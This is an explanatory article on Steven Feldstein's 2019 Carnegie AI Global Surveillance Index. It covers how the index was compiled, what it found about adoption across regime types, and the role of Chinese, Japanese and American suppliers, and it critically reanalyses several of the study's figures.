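# The AI Global Surveillance Index: Steven Feldstein's 2019 Carnegie study of which governments use AI surveillance and who supplies it

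## What is the AI Global Surveillance Index, and how was it made?

The AI Global Surveillance Index (AIGS Index) is a table of countries whose governments use artificial intelligence to watch people. Steven Feldstein, an American scholar of technology and human rights, compiled it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published it on 17 September 2019 as an appendix to his working paper, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. Feldstein looked for evidence on 176 countries and found enough to list 75. For each, he recorded the kinds of system in use and the companies that public sources connect with them.

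Feldstein was a deputy assistant secretary for democracy, human rights and labor in the US State Department from 2014 to 2017. When the index appeared in 2019, he held a chair in public affairs at Boise State University and a nonresident fellowship at Carnegie, where he now directs the programme on democracy, conflict and governance.

Eight months before the index, Feldstein argued in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019) that China was driving the spread of AI to authoritarian and illiberal governments. He opened that article with police body cameras in Malaysia, camera-bearing lampposts in Singapore, and a facial recognition deal in Zimbabwe. Such cases don't show how common the technology is, and in the working paper Feldstein complained that information on where and how governments use it was scarce. He set out to find which countries are adopting AI surveillance,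 which types they are deploying, and which countries and companies supply it. The answers differed somewhat from what he had expected. He told the Associated Press, in *Researchers* (2019), that he had thought use would centre on the Gulf states "or countries in China's orbit".

### The technologies that count

Feldstein counted three technologies as AI surveillance. They overlap, and a single project can involve more than one of them.

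A smart city or safe city platform is a network of cameras and other sensors across a city that sends data to a command centre. Cities buy such networks to manage traffic, direct ambulances or save energy, but Feldstein counted only those with a direct link to public security. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, markets platforms with that link to police forces under the name "safe city". Its project in Belgrade, the Serbian capital, called for 1,000 high-definition cameras at 800 locations, with software to recognise faces and licence plates. Huawei promoted similar technology with the story of a Serbian hit-and-run driver who had fled to China, where police arrested him within three days of receiving images from Serbian police. Serbian commentators warned that the same cameras could help the authorities suppress dissent in a country with endemic corruption and an increasingly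 authoritarian government.

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of images. Feldstein's definition also includes systems that scan crowds for demographic patterns or mood without identifying anyone. His example is Malaysia, where, according to the working paper, "security forces" had entered a partnership with the Chinese company Yitu to equip officers with facial recognition body cameras. In the earlier article, Feldstein wrote that the Auxiliary Force, a branch of the Royal Malaysia Police Cooperative, had announced the partnership in early 2018 and planned to eventually add real-time recognition, with instant alerts about people on criminal watch lists. Much of the public evidence on AI surveillance consists of similar announcements by agencies or vendors, and outsiders cannot easily see what follows.

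Smart policing means feeding large amounts of data (locations, past arrests, biometric records, social media posts) into an algorithm to investigate crimes, identify suspects or predict offences. Feldstein's most serious example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, a region of western China with about 13 million Turkic Muslims. The platform combines footage from CCTV and facial recognition cameras, data from devices that eavesdrop on wireless networks, scans of licence plates and identity cards at checkpoints, and health, banking and legal records. Algorithms search the data for patterns the authorities regard as threatening, and security forces pick up the people the system flags.

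Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials use to connect to the platform, which gave unusually direct evidence of the behaviours and people the system targets. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities detain some of those people and send them to political education camps. But smart policing is a wide category that also includes PredPol, a program that more than 60 American police departments used to forecast crime in areas as small as 500 by 500 feet.

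Feldstein also left out cloud computing, the "internet of things" (everyday devices that share data online) and automated border control. He called these enabling technologies, reasoning that AI surveillance may depend on them but that they are not directly responsible for it. A city's recognition cameras need cloud servers to process their images, but the same kind of server holds email and maps, so counting cloud computing would have included governments with no surveillance programme.

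This reasoning suits cloud computing much better than it suits border control. An automated border gate photographs a traveller, matches the face with a passport and checks the person against security watch lists, which is facial recognition by the paper's own definition. Feldstein mentions automated border controls among the tools that European democracies are "racing ahead to install", but no country could enter the index by installing them. The European Union was then testing iBorderCtrl, a system meant to detect lies from travellers' faces, in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, none of which has a row in the table. Feldstein kept the exclusion in his update, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*.

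### Collecting the evidence

The index covers 176 countries. Feldstein took the list from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that measures how democratic countries are. V-Dem covers all independent states except those with fewer than 250,000 people. Feldstein dropped the Palestinian territories and Zanzibar because other sources treated them inconsistently.

He then went through public material country by country, in English and other languages, including news articles, websites, company documents, academic work, reports by non-governmental organisations and submissions from experts. Most of the material dates from 2017 to 2019, with a little from as far back as 2012. The index therefore combines evidence from several years, and Feldstein thought it nearly impossible to establish which systems a government was running in any particular year.

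He sorted sources into three tiers of reliability:

- major newspapers and news magazines, such as the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and the *Financial Times*
- major national media outlets
- web articles, blog posts and other weakly supported material, which he used only after several other sources had corroborated it

The scheme is sensible but limited. It mostly ranks journalism, and Feldstein does not explain where a company's own brochure belongs. This gap matters because he used vendors' documents and knew they could mislead in both directions. Huawei has a reason to boast about new capabilities, while other firms and many governments play down their connection with surveillance and keep documents out of public view.

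Feldstein names eight countries that he left out because he found hints of AI surveillance but could not verify enough of the evidence: Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. A country missing from the table may therefore still use AI surveillance, since its absence means only that the project did not find enough public evidence. This is why Feldstein writes "at least" before his totals.

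Feldstein put the references into an open library on Zotero, a program for managing bibliographies. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, soon went through the library and sent him questions. His replies, in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, include coding rules that he had not spelled out in his own paper. He was interested in governments' use of the technology at scale, so he was more interested in a thousand facial recognition cameras linked to an operations centre than in a few standalone cameras in a police department.

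He also explained that a source tagged "smart city" counted towards the index only if it was also tagged "safe city". Markham, a Canadian city, was in the library for a system that detects leaks in water pipes and measures energy use in public buildings. Canada therefore has no tick for smart or safe cities. When IPVM pointed to another Canadian item, about shopping malls testing facial recognition, Feldstein agreed that a private developer's cameras did not belong there and removed the item.

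The Associated Press described the index as covering systems "either at the national or local level", so one city's cameras could put a country on the list.

One full-time researcher did this work with volunteer help. Covering 176 countries meant relying on desk research almost everywhere, and Feldstein acknowledged that checking on the ground would be useful. His interviews with officials and experts in Thailand in May 2019 show why. Somkiat Tangkitvanich, the president of a Thai research institute, told him that "the idea of a smart city is a joke". A minister had boasted to Somkiat about the smart city in Phuket and about plans to track tourists with wristbands, but Somkiat said that in practice the project amounted to free Wi-Fi.

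### One row of the table

Each row has ten columns after the country's name. Some hold background information that Feldstein took from other organisations, such as Freedom House's rating of internet freedom and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's ranking of military budgets. Kenya's row reads as follows.

| Column | Entry for Kenya | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Electoral autocracy | One of four classes, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy |
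| "Freedom on the Net 2018" status | Partly free | Freedom House's rating |
| Military spending ranking, 2018 | 69 | Position among the world's military budgets |
| BRI country? | ✓ | Kenya takes part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad |
| Smart/safe city? | ✓ | Public evidence of a platform with a security purpose |
| Facial recognition? | ✓ | Public evidence of government use |
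| Smart policing? | ✓ | Public evidence of government use |
| Chinese tech? | ✓ | Sources link a Chinese supplier to the country |
| U.S. tech? | (blank) | Feldstein recorded no American supplier |
| Key companies | Huawei, NEC, Safaricom | Suppliers that public sources mention |

Feldstein assigned each country a regime type by averaging its democracy ratings from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem, according to the notes to Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*. An average below 2.5 makes a country a closed autocracy, 2.5 to 4.9 an electoral autocracy, 5.0 to 7.9 an electoral democracy, and 8 or more a liberal democracy. He took these four names from a typology by V-Dem researchers, who define each class by its institutions, such as whether the country holds real multiparty elections and whether courts and parliament restrain the executive. Because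 his method differs from theirs, a country can have a different label in the index from the one V-Dem gives it.

The main Kenyan surveillance project that Feldstein describes is Huawei's in Nairobi. Huawei says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems there, along with a command centre that supports more than 9,000 police officers and 195 police stations. Feldstein presents this as a case of facial recognition, but the passage he quotes from Huawei describes high-definition video and a command centre and does not mention matching faces. Kenya's tick for facial recognition may well rest on other documents in the library. Readers cannot tell, because the table does not cite a source for any tick or show which company supplied which system.

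### What a tick leaves out

Each technology column records, yes or no, whether the technology has a documented presence in the country. Feldstein considered grading countries by how heavily they use AI surveillance but decided against it, arguing that so little was known about actual use that a score would introduce "a significant level of researcher bias". He was right to keep personal opinion out of the table and to avoid false precision. With evidence this uneven, a ten-point scale would have reflected how much journalists and vendors had written about a country as much as what its police were doing.

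A yes-or-no answer still requires judgement. If a few standalone cameras are too few and a thousand networked ones are enough, someone has to decide which cases in between count, and Feldstein published no numerical threshold.

Once a country passes that threshold, its ticks don't show the scale of its surveillance. *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (Global Issues, 2026) reported spending totals from a study of eleven African countries. Nigeria had spent over $470 million on surveillance technology, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. In the 2019 table, Nigeria has two ticks, Mauritius four and Kenya five. The comparison is rough because some of the spending may have come after the index, but the number of ticks clearly doesn't track spending. Ticks wouldn't register growth either. Ngugi's *Kenya joins the CCTV surveillance club* (2026)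 reported that Kenya's government now plans cameras with live command centres in Nairobi and five other towns, but these wouldn't add a tick because Kenya already has one for that technology.

The index also does not measure whether the surveillance systems work. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its systems covered. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that drew on the index, compared this claim with police figures in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019). The police had recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras arrived. Crime has many causes, so these figures do not prove that the cameras were useless, but they do not support Huawei's claim. Feldstein (2022) described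 similar cases in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*. In Lahore, Pakistan, the government installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years.

Then there is the law. Feldstein does not regard state surveillance as wrong in itself, and he accepts that tracking tools help to prevent terrorism. In the working paper he sets out three tests that international human rights law offers for judging a particular act of surveillance:

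- Domestic law must allow it, in public rules precise enough that people can adjust their conduct to them.
- It must be necessary and proportionate, which restricts it to what is "strictly and demonstrably necessary to achieve a legitimate aim".
- The interest behind it must be legitimate. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, took this to exclude surveillance that serves only a government, a regime or a power group.

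Feldstein did not apply these tests to each country because he would have needed to know whom each government was watching, why, and with whose authorisation. He judged that too much of this was "unknown and hidden". He also considered the tools "value neutral", meaning that a government's possession of them does not show that it uses them against democracy.

For the same reason, a tick isn't evidence of harm. China and France have ticks for the same three technologies, but the paper's examples from China include the platform used to pick out people for detention in Xinjiang, while those from France include a project to reduce crime in Marseille with an operations centre and nearly a thousand cameras.

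## Which countries were found to use AI surveillance, and how did liberal democracies compare?

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, or 43 percent. Facial recognition was the most common of the three technologies, used in 64 countries, followed by smart or safe city platforms in 56. The working paper's summary gives 52 countries for smart policing, but its section on the subject gives 53. Most of the 75 countries use at least two of the technologies, so the counts overlap.

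Governments in every region use AI surveillance, with East Asia and the Middle East standing out as keen adopters. Feldstein's index lists five of the six Gulf monarchies, all but Kuwait. Of the 19 Middle Eastern and North African countries in the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2018* (2019), not counting Palestine, 12 appear in Feldstein's index.

Sub-Saharan Africa also has 12 users, but it has far more countries, and Feldstein put its share at less than a quarter. He attributed this to technological underdevelopment, since the region contained 18 of the 20 countries with the lowest internet penetration. He expected the number to rise as Chinese companies pursued African customers. His explanation may be right, but thin coverage by the newspapers he relied on would produce the same pattern.

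### Regime type

Feldstein reported that 51 percent of liberal democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 41 percent of both electoral democracies and electoral autocracies, and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Of all his results, this one went most against his expectations.

Feldstein gave these shares only as percentages, but the country counts can be worked out. His published table lists 20 liberal democracies using AI surveillance, and 39 is the only class total for which 20 users round to 51 percent. The same method gives a single total for each of the other classes, and the four totals add up to 176, the number of countries in the study. In the table below, the shares are Feldstein's and the other figures are calculated from his table. The last column shows how many users each class would have if all four adopted at the overall rate of 43 percent.

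| Regime type | Countries | Users | Share | Users at the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 39 | 20 | 51% | 16.6 |
| Electoral democracy | 61 | 25 | 41% | 26.0 |
| Electoral autocracy | 49 | 20 | 41% | 20.9 |
| Closed autocracy | 27 | 10 | 37% | 11.5 |
| All | 176 | 75 | 43% | 75 |

Three or four more liberal democracies use AI surveillance than would at the overall rate, and no other regime type differs from its expected number by more than two. A chi-square test of these differences gives a value of about 1.7 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.64. This means that if the 75 users were picked at random from the 176 countries, differences at least this large would turn up about 64 percent of the time. Statisticians normally use the test to judge whether a pattern in a sample holds for a wider population, but the index already covers nearly every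 country in the world, so here the test only helps to show how small the differences are.

The gap between liberal democracies and other countries could easily be smaller still. Feldstein left out eight countries for lack of firm evidence, and none of them was a liberal democracy. (Hungary has the highest score of the eight from the Economist Intelligence Unit, at 6.63 out of 10.) Without them, 40 percent of the countries outside the liberal class use AI surveillance. Counting them as users would raise that to 46 percent and cut the gap from 11 percentage points to 5.

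Differences in disclosure probably also affect the comparison. A city council in a liberal democracy usually has to announce what it buys, and local reporters can ask about it, while a security ministry in a closed autocracy can keep its purchases secret. Some of the liberal democracies' lead may therefore reflect better documentation rather than wider use.

Feldstein sensibly concluded from his percentages that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption. His heading, "liberal democracies are major users", is also fair if it isn't taken to mean "the heaviest users". The figures support the claim that liberal democracies are about as likely as other countries to have these systems. That was still news in 2019, when much of the discussion treated AI surveillance as something China sold to autocrats.

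### How Singapore became an electoral democracy

The comparison also depends on how Feldstein classified countries. He averaged three democracy ratings, which avoids relying on one organisation's judgement but produces some odd labels, such as listing Singapore, Hong Kong and Morocco as electoral democracies.

Singapore and Hong Kong count as electoral democracies largely because the Economist Intelligence Unit defines democracy broadly. Its overall score combines elections with civil liberties, political culture, participation and how well the government functions. Hong Kong scored only 3.08 for its electoral process but 8.53 for civil liberties, the same as France, and 6.15 overall. Singapore scored 4.33 for elections and 6.38 overall. An electoral democracy needs an average of at least 5 across three ratings, so the other two need to average only about 4.4 for Hong Kong and 4.3 for Singapore.

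V-Dem, whose class names Feldstein borrowed, reserves this label for countries with free and fair multiparty elections. Readers who take it in that sense will be misled about both places. In the summer of 2019, protesters in Hong Kong were covering their faces to keep police from identifying them.

Morocco's classification as an electoral democracy is harder to explain. Freedom House's *Morocco* gives the country 39 points out of 100 and describes a king who can dissolve parliament and rule by decree. The Economist Intelligence Unit gave it 4.99 out of 10 and called it a "hybrid regime". For the average to reach 5, V-Dem would have had to rate Morocco at about 6.1 on the same ten-point scale, much higher than the other two. The label may be a mistake. Moving Morocco down a class would leave 40 percent of electoral democracies and 42 percent of electoral autocracies as users, so which group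 has the higher share depends on how this one country is classified.

The index labels five countries differently from V-Dem's own classification for 2018. V-Dem (2019) classed Chile and South Korea as electoral democracies, though both were close to the liberal class. It classed Serbia and Venezuela as electoral autocracies and Thailand as a closed autocracy. Using V-Dem's labels for these five changes the four shares to 49, 42, 42 and 37 percent. The order stays the same, but the share for liberal democracies falls below half.

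### Military spending

Feldstein suggested that military spending might predict the use of AI surveillance better than regime type does. Of the 50 countries that spent most on their armed forces in 2018, 40 (80 percent) use AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28 percent). That gap is far bigger than any between regime types. The pattern looks even stronger at the top of the table, where all 18 of the biggest spenders use AI surveillance.

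Feldstein reasoned that countries with large military budgets tend to have more money, more technical capacity and particular threats to worry about, and that a government that takes its security seriously will want the latest AI tools. He noted that these countries include poorer states such as Pakistan as well as Germany and Japan.

A simpler explanation is country size. The ranking uses total military spending rather than spending as a share of the economy, so it largely reflects how big countries are. India comes fourth and Brazil twelfth. A big country has many cities and police forces, and one city's system can be enough to put the whole country on the list. It also attracts more reporters and salesmen. Big countries would therefore be more likely to appear in the index even if military priorities had no influence on surveillance.

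The liberal democracies missing from the index fit this account. The Economist Intelligence Unit rated 20 countries as full democracies in 2018, and 12 of them are in the index. The other eight are Norway, Iceland, Sweden, Ireland, Finland, Luxembourg, Austria and Costa Rica. Most are rich, and none has a large population.

Wealth also matters, since camera networks are expensive, and so does state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its plans. A police force needs trained staff and usable records to get much use from a recognition system. Separating these influences would require comparing countries that have similar size, income and press coverage but differ in military spending. Feldstein did not do this, though he suggested that future research look at internal security budgets. Those would be a better place to start, because police forces and city governments are the main buyers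 of safe city platforms.

Unver and Ertan's *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2022) provides a somewhat fuller test. They combined Carnegie's data with data from Stanford University and the World Bank to model which countries import AI products from the United States and which from China. Military spending and income per head were two of the strongest predictors of American exports, but they found no robust pattern for Chinese exports. This suggests that military spending may help predict at least American sales beyond what a country's wealth predicts. However, Unver and Ertan were explaining where countries buy AI products, not whether they use AI surveillance, and their data overlap with Feldstein's.

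### What democracies were doing

The working paper's examples show what was happening in liberal democracies better than its percentages do. In 2016 the French port of Marseille began working with ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, on the Big Data of Public Tranquility project. Feldstein reported that its network of nearly a thousand cameras would double by 2020, and that local officials were promoting Marseille as the first safe city in France and Europe. In 2017 Huawei gave the northern town of Valenciennes a surveillance system as a showcase. It included better cameras and a command centre with software to detect unusual movements and crowds forming. Huawei's website also carried case studies from towns in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

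In the United States, Baltimore's police secretly hired an aircraft to photograph the whole city every second, for up to ten hours a day. The American Civil Liberties Union compared this to fitting every resident with a GPS ankle monitor. The police also used facial recognition to identify and arrest protesters, including during riots. Feldstein's dates for these events are unreliable. He attributes the account of the flights to a 2016 investigation, but the article he cites is from July 2019. He dates the riots to 2018 but cites a newspaper article from October 2016, so he probably meant the riots of 2015.

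The Israeli defence contractor Elbit Systems had built dozens of towers in Arizona, along the border with Mexico, that could spot a person 7.5 miles away. The American company Anduril Industries supplied border towers with cameras and radar that detected movement within two miles and used AI to tell people from animals. Feldstein was unsure how far US law covered these deployments.

The border towers and the Baltimore aircraft are serious examples of surveillance, but they don't fit the index's categories well. Neither is obviously a safe city platform, a facial recognition system or smart policing. The United States would still be listed as using these technologies without those two examples.

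Facial recognition in democracies also raised the more basic question of whether it worked. Feldstein cites an independent report on London's Metropolitan Police that found an error rate of 81 percent, meaning that about four in five of the people the system flagged as suspects were not the people the police wanted. But in US government tests of 127 algorithms, the failure rate for database searches fell from 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Feldstein explains the gap by saying that the software does very well in ideal conditions but much worse with bad weather or blurred photographs. Errors were also more common for women and people with darker skin, reaching nearly 35 percent for darker-skinned women in one set of results.

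In *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022), Feldstein reported that US states widely used facial recognition, including software that Clearview AI had developed with photographs taken from social media. Police also used recognition algorithms to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In Israel, which the index classes as an electoral democracy, the army was combining facial recognition with smartphones and video cameras to monitor Palestinians. The public often learned of such systems only after they were in use.

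### Adoption and abuse

Feldstein stressed the difference between having AI surveillance technology and abusing it, and his findings don't show that democracies use it as autocracies do. He wrote that European governments might buy it to control migration or track terrorists, while Egypt or Kazakhstan might want "remarkably similar" tools to suppress dissent. In his view, whether a government will use them for repression depends on the quality of its governance. He suggested asking whether it has a record of human rights violations, and whether it has a strong rule of law and independent institutions that can hold it to account.

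The working paper lists among its "key findings" that autocratic and semi-autocratic governments are more prone to abuse AI surveillance than liberal democracies are. This is plausible, and Xinjiang is strong evidence that a government without the restraints of a liberal democracy can do terrible things with these tools. But the index cannot support or test the finding, because it does not record abuse.

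A proper test would need separate measures of abusive surveillance and governance in each country, and these would be difficult to keep apart. If a record of human rights violations counts as bad governance, and abusive surveillance is itself a human rights violation, then bad governance will predict abuse almost by definition. It would be more informative to ask which institutions make a difference, for example whether courts that must approve each search prevent more abuse than a data protection agency that investigates afterwards. The index can't be used to answer that question.

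Feldstein's American examples also show that good institutions offer limited protection against abuse. Baltimore had courts, a free press and an elected city government, yet its police kept the surveillance flights secret. The FBI and US immigration officers searched millions of driving licence photographs without the drivers' knowledge or consent. Feldstein acknowledged that even democracies with robust oversight "frequently fail to adequately protect individual rights". Their main advantage may be that once a programme is exposed, journalists can report on it and citizens can sue.

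Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) criticise the opposite assumption, that AI is bound to favour autocracies because nobody there can restrain its use. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, they argue that AI creates pressures and opportunities under every kind of regime.

### From 18 countries to 47

Feldstein also claimed that AI surveillance was spreading rapidly. The index covers a single point in time and cannot show a trend by itself, so he used an earlier Freedom House report for comparison. That report, on internet freedom in 65 countries, had found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 18 of them. A year later, he wrote, the number had risen to 47.

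The first problem is that 47 appears to be the wrong number. It is the number of Freedom House's 65 countries that appear in the index, but the index lists no Chinese supplier for five of them (Canada, Colombia, Georgia, Lebanon and South Korea). Removing these leaves 42, including China itself.

Even with the corrected number, the two figures are not comparable, because the projects counted different things. The figure of 18 comes from a short passage in Shahbaz's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (2018) about Chinese companies supplying surveillance tools to governments "that lack respect for human rights". He described systems that combine AI with facial recognition to identify threats to public order. The Internet Society, a sponsor of the report, described the 18 a little differently in *Internet Freedom Declines Again, with 'Polarized Echo Chambers' Aiding Censorship Efforts* (2018),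 as countries that had bought monitoring technology or facial recognition systems from Chinese companies since January 2017.

Feldstein used broader criteria. He included safe city platforms and smart policing, accepted some sources from as early as 2012, and looked for Chinese suppliers under every kind of government. Seven of his 42 countries are liberal democracies: Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Shahbaz probably wouldn't have put many of these on a list of governments that lack respect for human rights. Shahbaz's analysts were also answering 21 questions about internet access, free expression and privacy in each country, while Feldstein's project was searching specifically for AI surveillance.

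Some of the increase may well be real, since Chinese companies were winning new contracts at the time. But a wider definition and a more thorough search would have raised the number even if no government had bought new surveillance technology. To measure growth, someone would have to apply Feldstein's rules to the evidence for both 2018 and 2019.

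## Which companies and countries supply the technology?

By Feldstein's count, Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 of the 75 countries in the index, including China itself, and American companies supplied it in 32. Many countries bought from both. Companies from France, Germany, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom also sold these systems abroad.

Feldstein linked Huawei to at least 50 countries. The largest supplier from outside China was NEC, a Japanese electronics company, with 14 countries. Three American companies followed: IBM with 11, the data analysis firm Palantir with 9 and the network equipment maker Cisco with 6. The table below shows how many rows of the index name each company, sorted by regime type. It also includes Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker. All the figures are calculated from the index.

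| Company | Countries | Liberal democracies | Electoral democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 49 | 9 | 16 | 24 |
| Hikvision | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| NEC | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| IBM | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Palantir | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Huawei's total reaches 50 countries if it includes China, because the table's row for China lists "Mult" (multiple) instead of naming domestic suppliers. IBM's eleventh country does not appear in the table. IPVM objected to ranking companies by number of countries, and such a count is a poor guide to a company's sales, though it is more useful for showing where each company does business. Palantir appears only in liberal democracies, while about half of Huawei's countries are autocracies.

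### What the main companies sold

Huawei mainly sells safe city platforms in this market, and it also sends staff to help set up and run the equipment. It sold Uganda's government a facial recognition system for $126 million. Huawei claims a much wider reach than the index shows. In its annual report for 2018, it said its safe city systems were in more than 700 cities across over 100 countries and regions, according to Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*. The company declined her request for a list of the countries.

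The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, four months before the index appeared. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on that list. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most electronic equipment before it is sold in the United States, stopped approving new Huawei products. These measures made it harder for Huawei to buy American components and to sell to Americans, but they did not stop a city in Africa or the Balkans from buying a Huawei platform.

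Hikvision mostly sells cameras and recording equipment, which other companies can build into their platforms. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in October 2019, three weeks after Feldstein's paper came out, for its role in what the official notice called "high-technology surveillance" and mass arbitrary detention in Xinjiang. The 2022 rules also blocked approval of new Hikvision equipment for uses such as public safety and guarding government buildings. ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026) still describes the company as the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment, though sanctions continue to limit its markets.

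NEC sells facial recognition software called NeoFace. British police use it to scan crowds in public places and, since 2023, to check individuals they photograph, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. NEC now also supplies a much more contested programme in the United States, where immigration officers photograph people's faces with an app called Mobile Fortify. NEC's software compares each picture with millions of government records, and the app returns possible names and dates of birth, Biometric Update reported after the government disclosed the supplier in January 2026.

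The immigration agency, ICE, gets match results from the border agency instead of buying the software itself. An inventory of AI systems at the Department of Homeland Security lists NEC as a vendor to the border agency, which runs the matching. In a lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago said the software was used more than 100,000 times between June 2025 and January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The department acknowledges that officers may photograph US citizens with it. NEC remains in the market, and in September 2026 Ohio's crime bureau was moving its statewide biometric system to a cloud service that NEC manages (Jadhav, 2026).

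IBM helped to coin the term "smart city", and police surveillance equipment is a major component of its design. Greitens mentions IBM projects in the Philippine cities of Makati, Cebu and Davao. In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. The letter did not rule out selling the other parts of a smart city platform, so IBM might still have belonged in some of the ten rows.

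### How much is China driving the spread?

Feldstein accepted that China supplied the technology to some governments with terrible human rights records, such as Venezuela's and Zimbabwe's, that could not otherwise have obtained it. But he wrote that China was selling to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian markets, and he rejected the idea that this was simply one autocracy equipping others.

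The index supports him on this. It lists a Chinese supplier in 14 of the 39 liberal democracies he studied (36 percent), 21 of the 61 electoral democracies (34 percent) and 27 of the 75 autocracies other than China (36 percent). Among countries that use AI surveillance, however, 70 percent of liberal democracies had a Chinese supplier, compared with 93 percent of autocracies.

Feldstein argued for treating Chinese suppliers differently partly because of how their sales are financed. He wrote that China's Export-Import Bank appeared to be helping Huawei's sales with subsidised loans, and named Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not otherwise get the technology. In the arrangement he describes in most detail, the Chinese government provides Mauritius with long-term finance on condition that it hires Chinese companies, and Mauritius then brings in Huawei to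 build its safe city. The index classes Mauritius as a liberal democracy, so China offers cheap credit to democracies as well as dictatorships.

Greitens describes a similar deal in the Philippines. In November 2018, during a visit by Xi Jinping, the Philippine government agreed to have Huawei and another Chinese company build a system with 12,000 cameras. The project was to cost 20.31 billion pesos, or close to $400 million, and a loan from the same bank was to cover 94 percent of it. The stated aims were to reduce crime by 15 percent and improve response times by 25 percent. Senators objected on privacy and security grounds, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data.

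Feldstein was also concerned about Huawei's conduct after a sale. He cited an August 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation which reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by intercepting encrypted messages and using mobile phone data to track their movements. Huawei denied the allegations. If the report is right, it is strong evidence that a supplier's staff can take part in repression. But intercepting messages and tracking phones are not among the three technologies in the index, and both can be done without AI. Huawei employees also reportedly encouraged Ugandan officials to visit Algiers to study the company's video surveillance system there, which is more closely related to the index. Uganda later bought a similar system.

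The study does not establish whether Huawei was acting for the Chinese state or for its own profit. Feldstein doubted the company's claims of independence, citing reports of large subsidies and an opaque ownership structure, but he called the question of intent "perplexing". He found no sign of a concerted Chinese sales campaign in his interviews in Thailand, where an interior ministry official told him that China "doesn't give AI—Thais have to ask". This is useful evidence against a uniform Chinese strategy, but it comes from a few interviews in one country, and China may have pushed sales harder elsewhere.

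Thai officials also told Feldstein that they avoided depending on any one foreign power. He saw the same pattern in Saudi Arabia, where Huawei was helping to build safe cities, NEC sold facial recognition cameras and the British arms company BAE had sold mass surveillance systems. He also included Google, Amazon and Alibaba for their cloud computing, which the index doesn't count as surveillance. From such cases he concluded that repressive countries "rarely" buy from a single source. That looks too strong, because his table lists only one company for 11 of the 29 autocracies other than China, though some of the 11 probably had other suppliers that he did not find.

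### The Belt and Road claim

Feldstein also saw "considerable overlap" between AI surveillance and the Belt and Road Initiative. As evidence, he writes in the paper's findings that 36 of the initiative's 86 member countries have significant AI surveillance technology. In the summary, however, he describes the 36 as the members where Chinese companies supply it.

Going by the description in the findings, countries in China's Belt and Road Initiative are no more likely to use AI surveillance than countries in the study as a whole. Of the 86 countries in the initiative, 36 (42 percent) use it, compared with 43 percent of all the countries studied.

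The summary's description suggests a larger role for China's infrastructure programme. If all 36 of these members have Chinese suppliers, they make up 42 percent of the programme's members, compared with 29 percent of non-members excluding China (26 of 89). Both percentages assume that all 86 members were among the 176 countries in the study. Members would then be more likely than other countries to buy from China, though not necessarily because of the programme. A government that already has close trade ties with China is more likely both to join and to consider a Chinese supplier.

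### What later studies found

For a new dataset, Greitens's team searched company documents, government sources and news reports in four languages, and found Chinese surveillance and public security platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Her threshold was higher than Feldstein's in one respect, because she required a full platform of the safe city type and did not count a city that had only bought Hikvision cameras.

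Greitens found relatively little correlation between how democratic a country is and whether it adopts a Chinese platform, which agrees with the nearly equal shares in the index. Countries were more likely to adopt one if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. She points out that the buyers are often mayors, governors or local police chiefs, who want less crime and more investment and may know little about cybersecurity. She reports these associations without the statistical results behind them, so readers can't judge how strong they are.

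*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough later study, found a clearer political pattern. The researchers began with the 1,300 items in the index's bibliography. They used software to identify the buyer, seller and date in each item, had research assistants check the results, and confirmed that 313 items referred to an actual AI trade deal. The other items may still be valid, because a source can document surveillance without mentioning an international sale.

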